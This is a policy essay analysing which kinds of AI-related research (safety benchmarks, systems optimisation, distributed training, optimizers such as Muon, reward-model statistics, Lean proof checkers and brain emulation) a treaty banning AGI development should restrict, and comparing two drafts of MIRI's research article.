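| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that people prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
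| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

The average correlation between two ordinary capability benchmarks is 67.5%. By that standard, the first three tests in the table track capability about as closely as a test can. A company could train a larger model, get higher scores on these tests and call that safety progress, a practice known as "safetywashing". The two tests with negative correlations better support an exemption. More capable models did worse on them, so the problems they measure do not go away as AI improves and need direct work.

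Later studies make a simple score-based rule look even less workable. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability scores than with one another, and for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was strongly negative. Tests presented as measuring the same safety property often gave conflicting results.

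In one question from a well-known bias test, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there is no way to tell. A biased model might name John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and accuracy on this test correlates more closely with reasoning scores than with scores on other bias tests. Refusal of harmful requests was an exception to this pattern. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on a separate test of answering harmless ones.

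Wang and colleagues showed how much safety benchmark results depend on the choice of metric. In one benchmark, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main metric and beat five of the 21 models tested. Models' accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated 0.71 with their scores on a general knowledge test, while their accuracy on the safe records alone correlated only 0.16. On another benchmark, the small and rather weak Llama 3.1 8B ranked as the safest of 18 models. That benchmark scores how much of a harmful task a model completes, so a model that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses.

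All these figures compare finished models, so a regulator cannot use them to determine whether a particular research project would raise capability. Work on a safety benchmark that has a low correlation with capability could still produce a dangerous method. But the figures are a good reason not to accept a safety benchmark score as proof that work deserves an exemption.

### An exemption or a loophole

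The best argument for exempting safety research is that banning it would waste the extra time a halt provides. People would also keep using existing models during a halt, and somebody would have to find the faults in those models. Researchers who feared prison might abandon that work unless the law clearly protected it.

The argument against exempting safety research is that every leading AI company already does it. Preference training would have qualified, and companies could describe much of post-training as alignment. Scher and colleagues note that OpenAI once had a team trying to automate alignment research with AI, and that Anthropic still has one. A system that can do that work well could probably do other AI research too, which is one of the abilities a ban is meant to prevent.

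The critics seem right to object to an exemption for anything called safety research. A narrower exemption could depend on what researchers do to the model. Examining, attacking and monitoring existing models does not change what they can do, so there is a strong case for leaving this work unrestricted, including most interpretability research. New ways of training general-purpose models would require permission, whatever their purpose. The regulator could then take models trained with the same amount of compute, with and without the new method, and compare them on capability tests that the applicant did not choose. A method that reduced flattery without changing other abilities would pass. Preference training would probably fail, and researchers could continue it only under monitoring.

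This would delay some valuable safety work and let through some findings about model internals that help designers. Researchers could reduce the second risk by showing a regulator any finding that suggests a better architecture before they publish it.

### Making the same calculation run faster

Computer systems research makes a calculation run faster or fit onto the available hardware. Usually the model learns much the same thing as before.

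FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, is a faster way of doing the Transformer's central calculation. For one piece of text, an attention head gives every piece j a score sⱼ and combines the information vⱼ that the pieces carry:

output = Σ e^(sⱼ) vⱼ / Σ e^(sⱼ)

A straightforward program calculates all the scores, writes them to the chip's main memory and reads them back. A passage of 8,000 pieces has 64 million scores per head, and moving them takes longer than the arithmetic. But both parts of the fraction are sums, so the chip can get the same answer, apart from rounding, by calculating a few scores at a time, adding them to running totals in its small, fast memory and discarding them.

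ZeRO, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2020, reduces the memory each chip needs when many chips train a model together. The simplest method gives each chip a complete copy of the model's parameters, their gradients (the latest corrections) and the optimizer's records. In a common arrangement, this takes 16 bytes per parameter, or 120 gigabytes for a model with 7.5 billion parameters, which is more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100. ZeRO gives each chip a share of this data and lets it fetch the rest from the others when needed. With 64 chips, each share is under 2 gigabytes.

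Low-precision arithmetic stores each number with fewer digits. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. With too few digits, small corrections round to zero and the model stops learning, so researchers have to find out which parts of the calculation still work at low precision.

These methods weaken a cap on hardware. For example, the two-year run to 10²⁴ FLOP on 16 unmonitored H100s would take one year at the chips' 8-bit speed. The methods don't directly weaken a cap on FLOP, because none of them reduces the number of operations that a given training run needs.

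Many people who don't develop language models also use this kind of systems research. *DeepSpeed4Science Initiative* (2023) describes efforts to apply AI systems engineering to scientific models such as OpenFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. OpenFold compares positions within a protein across many related proteins. With 5,000 positions and 5,000 related proteins, one attention step would produce a trillion scores, so OpenFold's users need to save memory at least as much as language model developers do.

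The gains from systems research are also limited. If a training run already uses half of a chip's rated speed, perfect software could only double the run's speed, and nobody can store a number in less than one bit. Better architectures and training methods have no known limit of this kind. Because systems research has limited gains and wide use, monitoring most of it is more reasonable than banning it.

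MIRI's limit on the number of chips allowed outside monitored facilities would provide some of that monitoring. Barnett estimates that the FlashAttention experiments used hardware equal to about 2.5 H100s, which is below that limit. ZeRO used the equivalent of about 50, so under the draft its inventors would have had to work in a monitored facility.

The case for a ban is much stronger for systems research that would undermine inspections. Scher and colleagues' draft would let inspectors slow the connections between chips, because training needs far faster connections than running a finished model does. A training method that worked well over slow connections could make this restriction useless, even if it didn't reduce the number of operations training requires.

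### From phone keyboards to training without a data center

Such methods come partly from privacy research. Google researchers developed federated learning in the mid-2010s so that phones could improve a shared model, such as one that suggests the next word on a keyboard, without uploading what people typed. Each phone receives a copy of the model, trains it for a while on its own data and sends back only the changes. A server averages the changes and distributes the new version. Because phones have slow and unreliable connections, the designers wanted as few exchanges as possible.

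A company with several distant data centers has the same problem with connections, though not with privacy. In ordinary training, chips exchange corrections after every round, which is impractical over long distances. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, published in 2023, adapted the federated method so that each group of chips trains alone for many rounds before the groups combine their changes. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that in later tests on models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo cut communication more than 100-fold and still did better than ordinary training.

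*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which a developer spreads a run over several clusters, from decentralised training, in which volunteers contribute the hardware. Policy discussions often confuse the two. Both could make a run harder to detect and shut down, and a developer could divide a run into pieces small enough to escape reporting rules.

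Some critics conclude that governing AI through compute is hopeless. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Mueller's position that AI compute is "just distributed computing", which no government could control without controlling computer networks in general. The paper treats this as the strongest sceptical view in the literature, and warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade.

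In a May 2026 MIRI study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) used results from published experiments to simulate large training runs spread across clusters too small for regulators to track. According to MIRI's summary, developers could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold this way. Passing 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest threshold now in regulation, would require less than $4 billion of hardware. Rahman considers such costs unappealing but not prohibitive for someone determined to build a frontier model.

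This result is striking because it comes from an organisation whose own treaty relies on finding large clusters, although a simulation may miss practical problems that appear when thousands of sites train together. It also falls well short of Mueller's conclusion. At $500,000 for 16 H100s, $4 billion would buy about 8,000 clusters of the largest size that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored. Somebody would have to buy, house and operate them without a supplier, accountant or employee exposing the project. Rahman's countermeasures target those weaknesses and include chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblower protection, and limits on the memory and computing power of unregistered clusters.

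Scher suggests that governments may want to prohibit research on decentralized training because it endangers verification. The case for a ban is strong for general-purpose models, since training over slow connections matters mainly to developers who lack a large data center or want to avoid one. The hospitals with the shared diagnostic model have a good reason to use federated learning, and a regulator could let them continue if they train only medical models of modest size and do not test the method on language models. But a ban would come too late to remove the danger, because the methods in Rahman's simulation are already public. A government would have to rely mainly on tracking chips, and a research ban could only keep evasion from becoming easier.

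## Sorting mathematics, statistics, optimization and neuroscience

Mathematics, statistics, optimization and neuroscience are upstream fields whose results can be adapted to AI. For each field, a drafter can restrict the research itself, only the work of adapting it to AI, or neither. The right choice depends on how much work the adaptation takes and who else needs the original research.

### How optimization led to Muon

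Optimization is the study of finding the best value of something, such as the shortest delivery route or the smallest forecasting error. Airlines, factories and power grids depend on it, and so does neural network training. The basic rule for training a neural network is a version of one that the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published in 1951.

Robbins and Monro wanted to find the right setting for something when every measurement is noisy. Suppose a doctor is looking for the dose of a drug at which half of all patients respond. She gives a patient the dose xₙ and records yₙ as 1 if he responds and 0 if he doesn't. The target, α, is 0.5, and her next dose is

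xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − aₙ(yₙ − α)

The dose goes down after a response and up otherwise. The steps aₙ have to shrink so that the noise averages out, but if they shrink too fast, the dose may stall before it reaches the right value. Robbins and Monro proved that, under fairly general conditions, both problems are avoided by steps such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., whose sum grows without limit but whose squares have a finite sum.

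A developer training a neural network looks for parameters at which the average slope of the error is zero, but she measures the slope, g, on only a few random examples at a time. With a target of zero and a step size η, the same rule becomes

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηgₜ

This rule moves every parameter in proportion to its slope. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, gives each parameter its own step size. Apart from some small corrections, it works like this:

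mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηmₜ / √vₜ

Here m is a running average of the slope, and v is a running average of its square. If one parameter's slope stays at 100 and another's at 0.01, the basic rule moves the first parameter 10,000 times as far as the second. Adam divides each slope by its usual size, so both parameters move by about η. A variant called AdamW became the standard optimizer for language models.

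Most of a language model's parameters sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, and Adam ignores that arrangement. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes use of it. For a matrix W of parameters, *NorMuon* (2025) gives the rule as

Mₜ = μMₜ₋₁ + gₜ

Oₜ = orthogonalized Mₜ

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − ηOₜ

Any matrix combines a set of directions, each with its own strength. Orthogonalizing it keeps the directions and makes the strengths equal. The purpose, according to *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), is to make the model learn in rare directions as well as in the few that would otherwise dominate.

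Working out the directions exactly would take too long in every round of training. Muon instead uses the Newton-Schulz iteration, which goes back to a method for inverting matrices that Günther Schulz published in 1933. In its classical form, the iteration repeatedly replaces each strength s with 1.5s − 0.5s³, which brings it closer and closer to 1. Muon's version has different coefficients, which *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) lists:

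s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

If one direction starts with a strength of 0.8 and another with 0.01, five rounds of the classical iteration raise the weak one to only 0.08. Five rounds of Muon's version bring the two strengths to about 1.1 and 0.7, which is close enough to equal for training.

Estimates of Muon's benefit differ. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) cites a finding that Muon doubles compute efficiency compared with AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* tuned the competing optimizers more carefully and found a smaller advantage, which fell from 1.4 times for models with 100 million parameters to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion. Developers of large models evidently think Muon is worthwhile, since *Turbo-Muon* (2025) lists Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two leading Chinese models, among those trained with it.

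A ban on optimization research would have been a very poor way to stop the optimizer Muon. It would have cost airlines and power companies a great deal, and Schulz's contribution to Muon was already 91 years old. A ban on developing optimizers for general-purpose models would have covered Muon almost from the start. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) recounts that Muon's early success was a record in a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

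That contest uses eight H100s, so inspectors enforcing MIRI's hardware limit would not have noticed it. They would have had a better chance of noticing when developers moved Muon to larger models. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes a factor that the developers of one such model, Moonlight, added to keep Muon's updates about as large as AdamW's. Training Moonlight took roughly 10²³ FLOP, ten times MIRI's threshold for monitoring, and training Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴, three times the threshold for a ban.

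It seems safe to leave purely numerical work on the iteration unrestricted. *Turbo-Muon* rescales each matrix beforehand so that four rounds can replace five. Chemists use similar iterations to calculate how electrons behave, and a chemist could find the same kind of shortcut for those calculations. Such a shortcut can save a developer at most the time that training spends on the iteration.

The weather researcher's optimizer is a harder case because there is almost no adaptation left to restrict. A government would have to choose between letting her publish freely and reviewing her paper first. Review seems justified for new neural network optimizers that save a lot of compute, but not for the rest of the field.

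### The statistics behind reward models and image generators

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a way to rank items when people can only compare them in pairs, as in a taste test. They gave each item i a positive strength pᵢ, and the probability that a judge prefers i to j is

P(i preferred to j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

If one recipe has a strength of 3 and another a strength of 1, judges should choose the stronger one 3 / (3 + 1) = 75% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how this fraction, pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ), became the formula for training a reward model, the part of preference training that scores a language model's answers. Writing each strength as a power of e, pᵢ = e^rᵢ, and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^rᵢ gives 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)).

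The two formulas are equivalent, but a score r can be any number, positive or negative, which suits the output of a neural network. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used the model for preference training, as *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) notes. Bradley and Terry had estimated one strength for each item on a fixed list. Nobody can list every answer a language model might give, so developers train a network to calculate a score for any answer.

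Training minimises a loss, −log P, for each pair of answers that people have compared, where P is the probability the network gives to the answer they chose. If the network scores both answers equally, the loss is 0.69. Scoring the preferred answer two points higher reduces the loss to 0.13, and scoring it two points lower raises it to 2.13. Adjusting the network to reduce this loss over many thousands of comparisons teaches it to predict what people will choose.

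Developers then change the language model so that it gives high-scoring answers without moving too far from its original behaviour. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the ideal result:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/τ)

τ controls how closely the model stays to its earlier behavior. If τ is 1 and two answers were equally likely before, the one that scores two points higher becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the other. Developers can't apply this formula to every possible answer, so they approximate the result with reinforcement learning.

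Restricting the Bradley-Terry model would have accomplished very little. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already devised the same model in 1929 to rank chess players, and developers could also do without it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, so an ordinary classifier, a program that sorts examples into two groups, can replace Bradley-Terry. The paper compares the two approaches in more than 12,000 experimental setups with six language models. Training a general model on people's judgments had no easy substitute, and that step is machine learning research by any definition.

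Score matching took a shorter route from statistics to AI. It deals with probabilities that nobody can calculate in full. To know how probable an image x is, a statistician can give it a weight q(x) and divide by Z, the total weight of all possible images:

p(x) = q(x) / Z

For black-and-white images of only 28 by 28 pixels, Z has about 10²³⁶ terms. In 2005 Aapo Hyvärinen showed how to fit such a model without Z. His method uses the score, which is the direction in which an image becomes more probable most quickly. (This score has nothing to do with the scores in a reward model.) In symbols,

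score(x) = ∇log p(x) = ∇log q(x) − ∇log Z = ∇log q(x)

The last term disappears because Z is the same for every image, so its slope is zero.

In 2011, Pascal Vincent found a practical way to learn the score by adding random noise to pictures and training a network to estimate the noise. For noise of size σ, the score of the noisy picture equals minus the best estimate of the noise (in units of σ) divided by σ, so the network's estimate also gives the direction towards more probable pictures. In 2019, Yang Song and Stefano Ermon used this to generate images with a program that started from pure noise and moved step by step towards more probable pictures. Image generators based on closely related methods, such as Stable Diffusion, reached the public in 2022.

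Hyvärinen's work on score matching was used in AI only 14 years later, compared with 65 years for Bradley and Terry's work. Score matching now helps AlphaFold 3 predict the shapes of molecules and Google DeepMind's GenCast forecast the weather. Most language models still generate text one piece at a time and don't use it. A ban on score matching would therefore have hurt application-specific AI most.

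In both cases, the prohibition should restrict the adaptation to general-purpose models, not the research that precedes it. Banning the whole field of statistics would also be unrealistic because it has too many other uses, from drug trials to election polls.

### Mathematics and proof checkers

Most mathematics needs no restriction, because few theorems have an obvious use in AI and most are several steps from any product. But mathematical work on neural networks themselves can be directly useful in training them. In 2022 Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI used the theory of extremely wide networks to choose training settings on a small model that would also suit a large one. Tuning a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters this way cost 7% as much as training it. A ban on pretraining research would cover this method without mentioning mathematics.

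Machine-checked proof is harder to classify. A proof assistant such as Lean is a programming language for mathematics, with a small central program, called the kernel, that checks every step of a proof. Lean users share a library of checked results called Mathlib. Mathematicians built these tools to catch errors, but the tools are also well suited to training AI models, because a model can attempt millions of proofs and have each one reliably checked without a human.

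*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used Lean in this way to train AlphaProof. The model receives what it has proved so far and what remains, then proposes a tactic, a short command that advances the proof. Lean runs the command and returns the updated state of the proof. The model loses one point for each tactic, so training favors short proofs.

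AlphaProof first learned from about 300 billion pieces of code and mathematical text, then from 300,000 examples of tactics that people used in Mathlib. It learned Lean's rules from these examples, but it needed far more problems to practise on. The team therefore used a language model to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, often in several versions, which produced some 80 million formal problems. Mistakes in translation did little harm, because a wrongly translated problem is still a statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

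DeepMind's system, built around AlphaProof, solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and, together with a separate geometry program, earned the equivalent of a silver medal. Other developers have since used the approach. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two newer Lean systems each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for American undergraduates. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) cites several language models that companies trained with help from Lean, including two from DeepSeek.

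In 2026, AI agents formalized two major proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presents a Lean proof that dozens of Claude agents wrote in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from one researcher. It has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Axiom Math, a start-up, then directed AI agents to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the agents wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days and found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record that needed resolving.

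Neither project was mainly a search for new mathematics. Kevin Buzzard, who has £1 million over five years for his own formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Anthropic's proof reveals essentially nothing mathematically. He was excited because it showed that AI could soon check modern research as mathematicians produce it and expose arguments with missing steps. A ban that stopped this would deprive mathematicians of a valuable way to check their work.

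The Fermat proof matters for AGI mainly because a general-purpose model wrote it. AlphaProof can only write Lean, so a regulator could reasonably treat it as application-specific. Anthropic used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. It says that writing Lean also seems to help Claude prove new results, because Claude can test a hypothesis by formalizing part of the argument. This is an observation, not a controlled test, and it leaves open how much practice with proofs improves a model outside mathematics. But it does suggest that a checker can make a general model more useful even without further training.

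Restricting the libraries would now make little difference to developers. Axiom followed its first proof with a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes it as a 16-million-line library that both researchers and AI agents can import. This library and the two earlier proofs, all released between September and November 2026, total about 72 million lines, more than 25 times the size of Mathlib. Not all of it is good teaching material. According to Anthropic's guide to the Fermat proof, most of the proof's text is machine-written and not yet in a form suitable for Mathlib. But a company that can generate this much checked text, or 80 million practice problems, no longer depends on mathematicians to write such material.

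The training run is easier to restrict. AlphaProof's main phase of reinforcement learning took about 80,000 chip-days, or 6 × 10²⁴ operations at the chips' rated speed. Even if the chips achieved only 2% of that speed, the run would have exceeded MIRI's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP. Smaller runs could stay below the limit, so a research ban should also cover new ways of training general-purpose models against a proof checker, and large problem sets that developers build for that purpose. The ban need not cover Lean, Mathlib or the mathematicians who write proofs for people to use.

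This also settles the hypothetical case of mathematicians building a proof library, which a test based on effects did not clearly resolve. Someone might train an AI model on their library, but the law can hold the trainer responsible for that.

### What neuroscience has given AI

The artificial neuron began as a model of a real one. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a nerve cell as a switch that turns on when enough of its inputs are on. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt added adjustable connections so that a network could learn from its errors. A unit in a modern network still adds up its inputs, each multiplied by an adjustable weight, and passes the sum through a simple function.

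AI took a more specific idea from research on the visual cortex. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in cats' brains that responded to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the visual field. Other cells responded to the same edge even when it moved slightly. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a network with alternating layers of the two cell types, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a related network to read handwritten postcodes.

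These networks, called convolutional networks, apply the same small filter across the whole image, so they need far fewer parameters. A filter of 5 by 5 pixels has 25 weights, while connecting every pixel of a 28 by 28 image separately to every point of the filter's 24 by 24 output would take about 450,000. Convolutional networks dominated image recognition for most of the 2010s.

Dopamine is the third famous example, but here the main idea reached neuroscience from AI. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton set out in 1988, teaches a program to predict future rewards. After each step, the program calculates how much better or worse things look than it expected:

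δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward it has just received, V is its prediction of rewards to come, and γ slightly reduces the value of later rewards. Suppose a monkey has learned that a light means juice worth one point, and γ is close to 1. When the light comes on unexpectedly, δ is 1. When the juice arrives as predicted, δ is 0, and if the juice fails to arrive, δ is −1. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that monkeys' dopamine cells behave almost exactly this way. The cells fire when the light comes on, do not respond to juice the monkey expects, and go quiet when that juice fails to arrive.

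Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto drew on experiments on animal learning, so psychology arguably deserves part of the credit. Programmers had the method years before dopamine research confirmed it.

Researchers disagree about how much neuroscience has contributed to AI. In a 2017 review, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and three colleagues argued that AI researchers had repeatedly drawn new ideas from neuroscience, along with evidence that existing ideas were worth pursuing. Anthony Zador and colleagues went further in 2023, calling neuroscience an essential driver of progress in AI and urging more investment in research that combines the two. Samuel Gershman examined the historical claims in 2024 and concluded that the brain had inspired AI researchers only loosely, and that most ideas had passed from AI to neuroscience. Sutton himself argued in 2019 that general methods using ever more computing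 power tend to outperform attempts to build human ways of thinking into AI systems.

Gershman's view seems closer to the truth about recent progress. Neuroscience contributed the neuron model and the convolutional network, but both date from before 1990. The advances behind today's language models, such as the Transformer, the Adam optimizer and training on trillions of words, owe little to any discovery about the brain. The Transformer has also replaced convolutional networks in much of image recognition.

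The case for covering neuroscience is stronger when a drafter considers future research. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), 150,000 times as many. Scher and colleagues take this gap as a sign that far more efficient learning methods exist. The brain evidently uses one, but nobody knows whether neuroscientists will find it or whether it would work on a chip.

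### Brain maps and brain emulation

Neuroscience might also lead to AGI without improving existing AI. A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces what happens inside a particular brain. A faithful emulation of a human brain would perform at human level across nearly all cognitive tasks, so it would count as AGI. It would copy its abilities from the brain instead of learning them, so a cap on training compute might not apply to it.

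Building a brain emulation requires a connectome, a map of every neuron and its connections. To make one, researchers preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and use AI to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the AI's mistakes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost fell from $16,500 per neuron for the first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, to about $100 in recent projects on zebrafish larvae.

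In September 2026, scientists published a map of the 166,700 neurons in a male fruit fly's entire brain and nerve cord, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. The last column of the table shows what a complete map would cost at $100 per neuron.

| Animal | Neurons | Progress on the map | Cost at $100 per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | 302 | Complete | $30,200 |
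| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Several brains imaged, correction under way | $10 million |
| Male fruit fly | 166,700 | Complete | $17 million |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About a cubic millimetre | $7 billion |
| Human | About 86 billion | About a cubic millimetre | $8.6 trillion |

The last two figures are probably too low for current methods, because mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes, which makes correction slower. The images of even a small mammal's brain could fill an exabyte, or a million terabytes.

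A map shows which cells connect, but not how strongly or quickly they respond, so it isn't enough to build an emulation. Researchers have to record a living brain to learn that. Nobody has recorded every individual signal from at least 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. In mice, researchers can follow about a million neurons, but only with a slower method that misses single signals. Zanichelli and colleagues add that nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. Researchers have simulated networks approaching the size of a human brain, but with greatly simplified cells and without the data to make them behave like a real brain.

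Lifelike movement in a simulated fly is weak evidence that the model controlling it works as a fly's brain does. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulation of a fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, to a simulated body, which then performed several behaviours (The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*). Two weeks later, other researchers showed that a network based on a worm's connectome could also control a simulated fly. A worm has no legs or wings, so its wiring can't account for how the simulated fly used them. Deep learning probably made up for the wrong brain, a risk that The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* discusses. By Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, a model is an emulation only if it produces the behaviour through the same internal processes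 as the brain.

This evidence largely supports how MIRI's draft treats the field. Scher and colleagues list connectomics and brain-inspired AI only as possible later additions to the ban, along with fast genetic algorithms (which improve programs by mutation and selection) and "good old-fashioned AI" (in which people write a system's rules by hand). None of these appears close to producing AGI. Banning connectomics today would slow research on brain diseases and do very little to prevent AGI.

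The draft's condition for adding an approach is that it seems likely to lead to ASI. This condition is vague, but the vagueness matters less for brain-inspired AI than for brain emulation. If neuroscientists discovered how children learn from so few words, somebody would still have to build the discovery into a general-purpose model. That work is machine learning research, and a ban on new training methods would cover it without mentioning the brain. A law would need to name neuroscience only to cover routes to ASI that don't use such models, mainly emulation.

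A government could wait for clear signs that brain emulation was becoming practical, such as a validated emulation of a mouse or a large fall in the cost of mapping. Another 165-fold fall, like the one since the worm was mapped, would cut the price of a human map to about $52 billion. Regulators would probably have time to react, because mapping a mammal's brain would take expensive microscopes and enormous amounts of storage, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

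Until then, neuroscience should remain unrestricted, including the hypothetical project to map a mouse's brain. Drafters would need to take some care to keep it so. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes how Google used AI to help make the fruit fly map. A broad presumption against research at leading AI companies could accidentally stop that work.

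## Wording the clause

MIRI has published two versions of its treaty article on research, and one restricts some ordinary projects that the other allows. *Article VIII* of the model treaty accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's book restricts almost any improvement in AI methods. The version that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 was meant to serve the same purpose but is much narrower.

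### Two versions of the same article

The book's version restricts any research that falls into one of five categories:

- improvements to the methods for creating frontier models that would raise capability or make AI development, deployment or use more efficient
- distributed or decentralised training, and training methods suited to consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
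- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient AI chips

The later version begins with a general test that restricts "only research that would materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification (the checks on whether states comply). Its category for training methods covers only those that would "significantly" raise the capabilities of general-purpose systems toward superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the compute they need. Distributed training counts if it would enable ASI development outside monitored facilities. The two chip categories are unchanged. Under a separate paragraph, application-specific research is "permitted and encouraged" if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. The examples given are drug discovery, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks.

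The book's version restricts the weather researcher's work on her optimizer, because it covers optimizers and has no exception for people who improve them for another purpose. The later version probably allows her to continue, because a saving of one third is probably not dramatic and her application resembles one that the text encourages.

The difference is larger for a hospital program that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations, using rules that pharmacists wrote by hand. Because the program doesn't use machine learning, the book's third category, read literally, restricts research on it. Such programs have existed since the 1970s, and hardly anyone expects one to become an AGI. The later version permits this research because it is a medical application.

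The later, narrower text also covers work that the book's broader one misses. Suppose an engineer finds a way to disguise a training run as ordinary chatbot use, so that inspectors monitoring power consumption and network traffic don't notice it. Her method makes no model more capable or efficient, and it fits none of the book's five categories, even though the article's opening lists protecting the treaty's measures among its purposes. The later text restricts her work because undermining verification is half of its general test. It also says that restricted research "includes" the listed categories, so it can cover work that nobody thought to list.

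The later version seems better overall, but "dramatically" is a poor choice. Much of the steady fall in compute needs that worries Scher and colleagues may come from modest improvements. Five methods as good as the weather researcher's optimizer would cut the compute needed 7.6-fold if their gains multiply, slightly more than MIRI's figure for the Transformer. With "dramatically" in the text, the clause might prohibit another advance as large as the Transformer but allow all five methods.

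The commentary printed with the article, by contrast, says the ban would need to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". A regulator who read both could not tell whether modest gains count. The commentary also covers better methods for running a finished model, while the article's category for methods mentions only training. The book's version is clearer on this point because it explicitly covers the efficiency of "deployment, or use".

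Neither version mentions safety research. In an online discussion of the later draft, one critic warned that banning AI research would badly slow alignment work. A defender replied that safety researchers could ask the governing body for more computing power when they needed it. They may well get it, but the text gives them no right to it, and a researcher deciding on a career would want a firmer assurance.

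### Controlled research, banned research and forbidden help

Both versions use the controlled and banned tiers. States must let the treaty organisation's Research Controls division review controlled research, and must stop everyone in their territory from conducting banned research.

The two tiers are useful because much work, such as faster software for scientific models, deserves supervision more than prohibition, but neither version gives a criterion for assigning work to a tier. A new method for compressing models could go into either one, and its inventor could cite nothing in the text to argue for one over the other. Controlled research also carries the risk that a method submitted for review could spread among the governments the treaty is supposed to restrain, since every member state has a representative in the division. The articles on research contain no rule against this.

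Another paragraph forbids states to "assist, encourage, or share" banned research. The kinds of help it lists are funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, providing controlled tools or chips, and facilitating collaboration. Scher and colleagues explain that the list is long so that nobody can evade the ban by splitting a project among countries. Their example is a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three states is responsible for stopping its part.

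Publishing and funding are probably the most important items, since few researchers would continue without either. Teaching is the most troublesome, because a professor who explains the Transformer to undergraduates is passing on research that a ban would forbid today, but is not doing new research. The article does not say whether its prohibition extends to work that was public before the treaty. If it does, it would cover thousands of textbooks and lecture courses, yet people who already have them would keep almost all of that knowledge.

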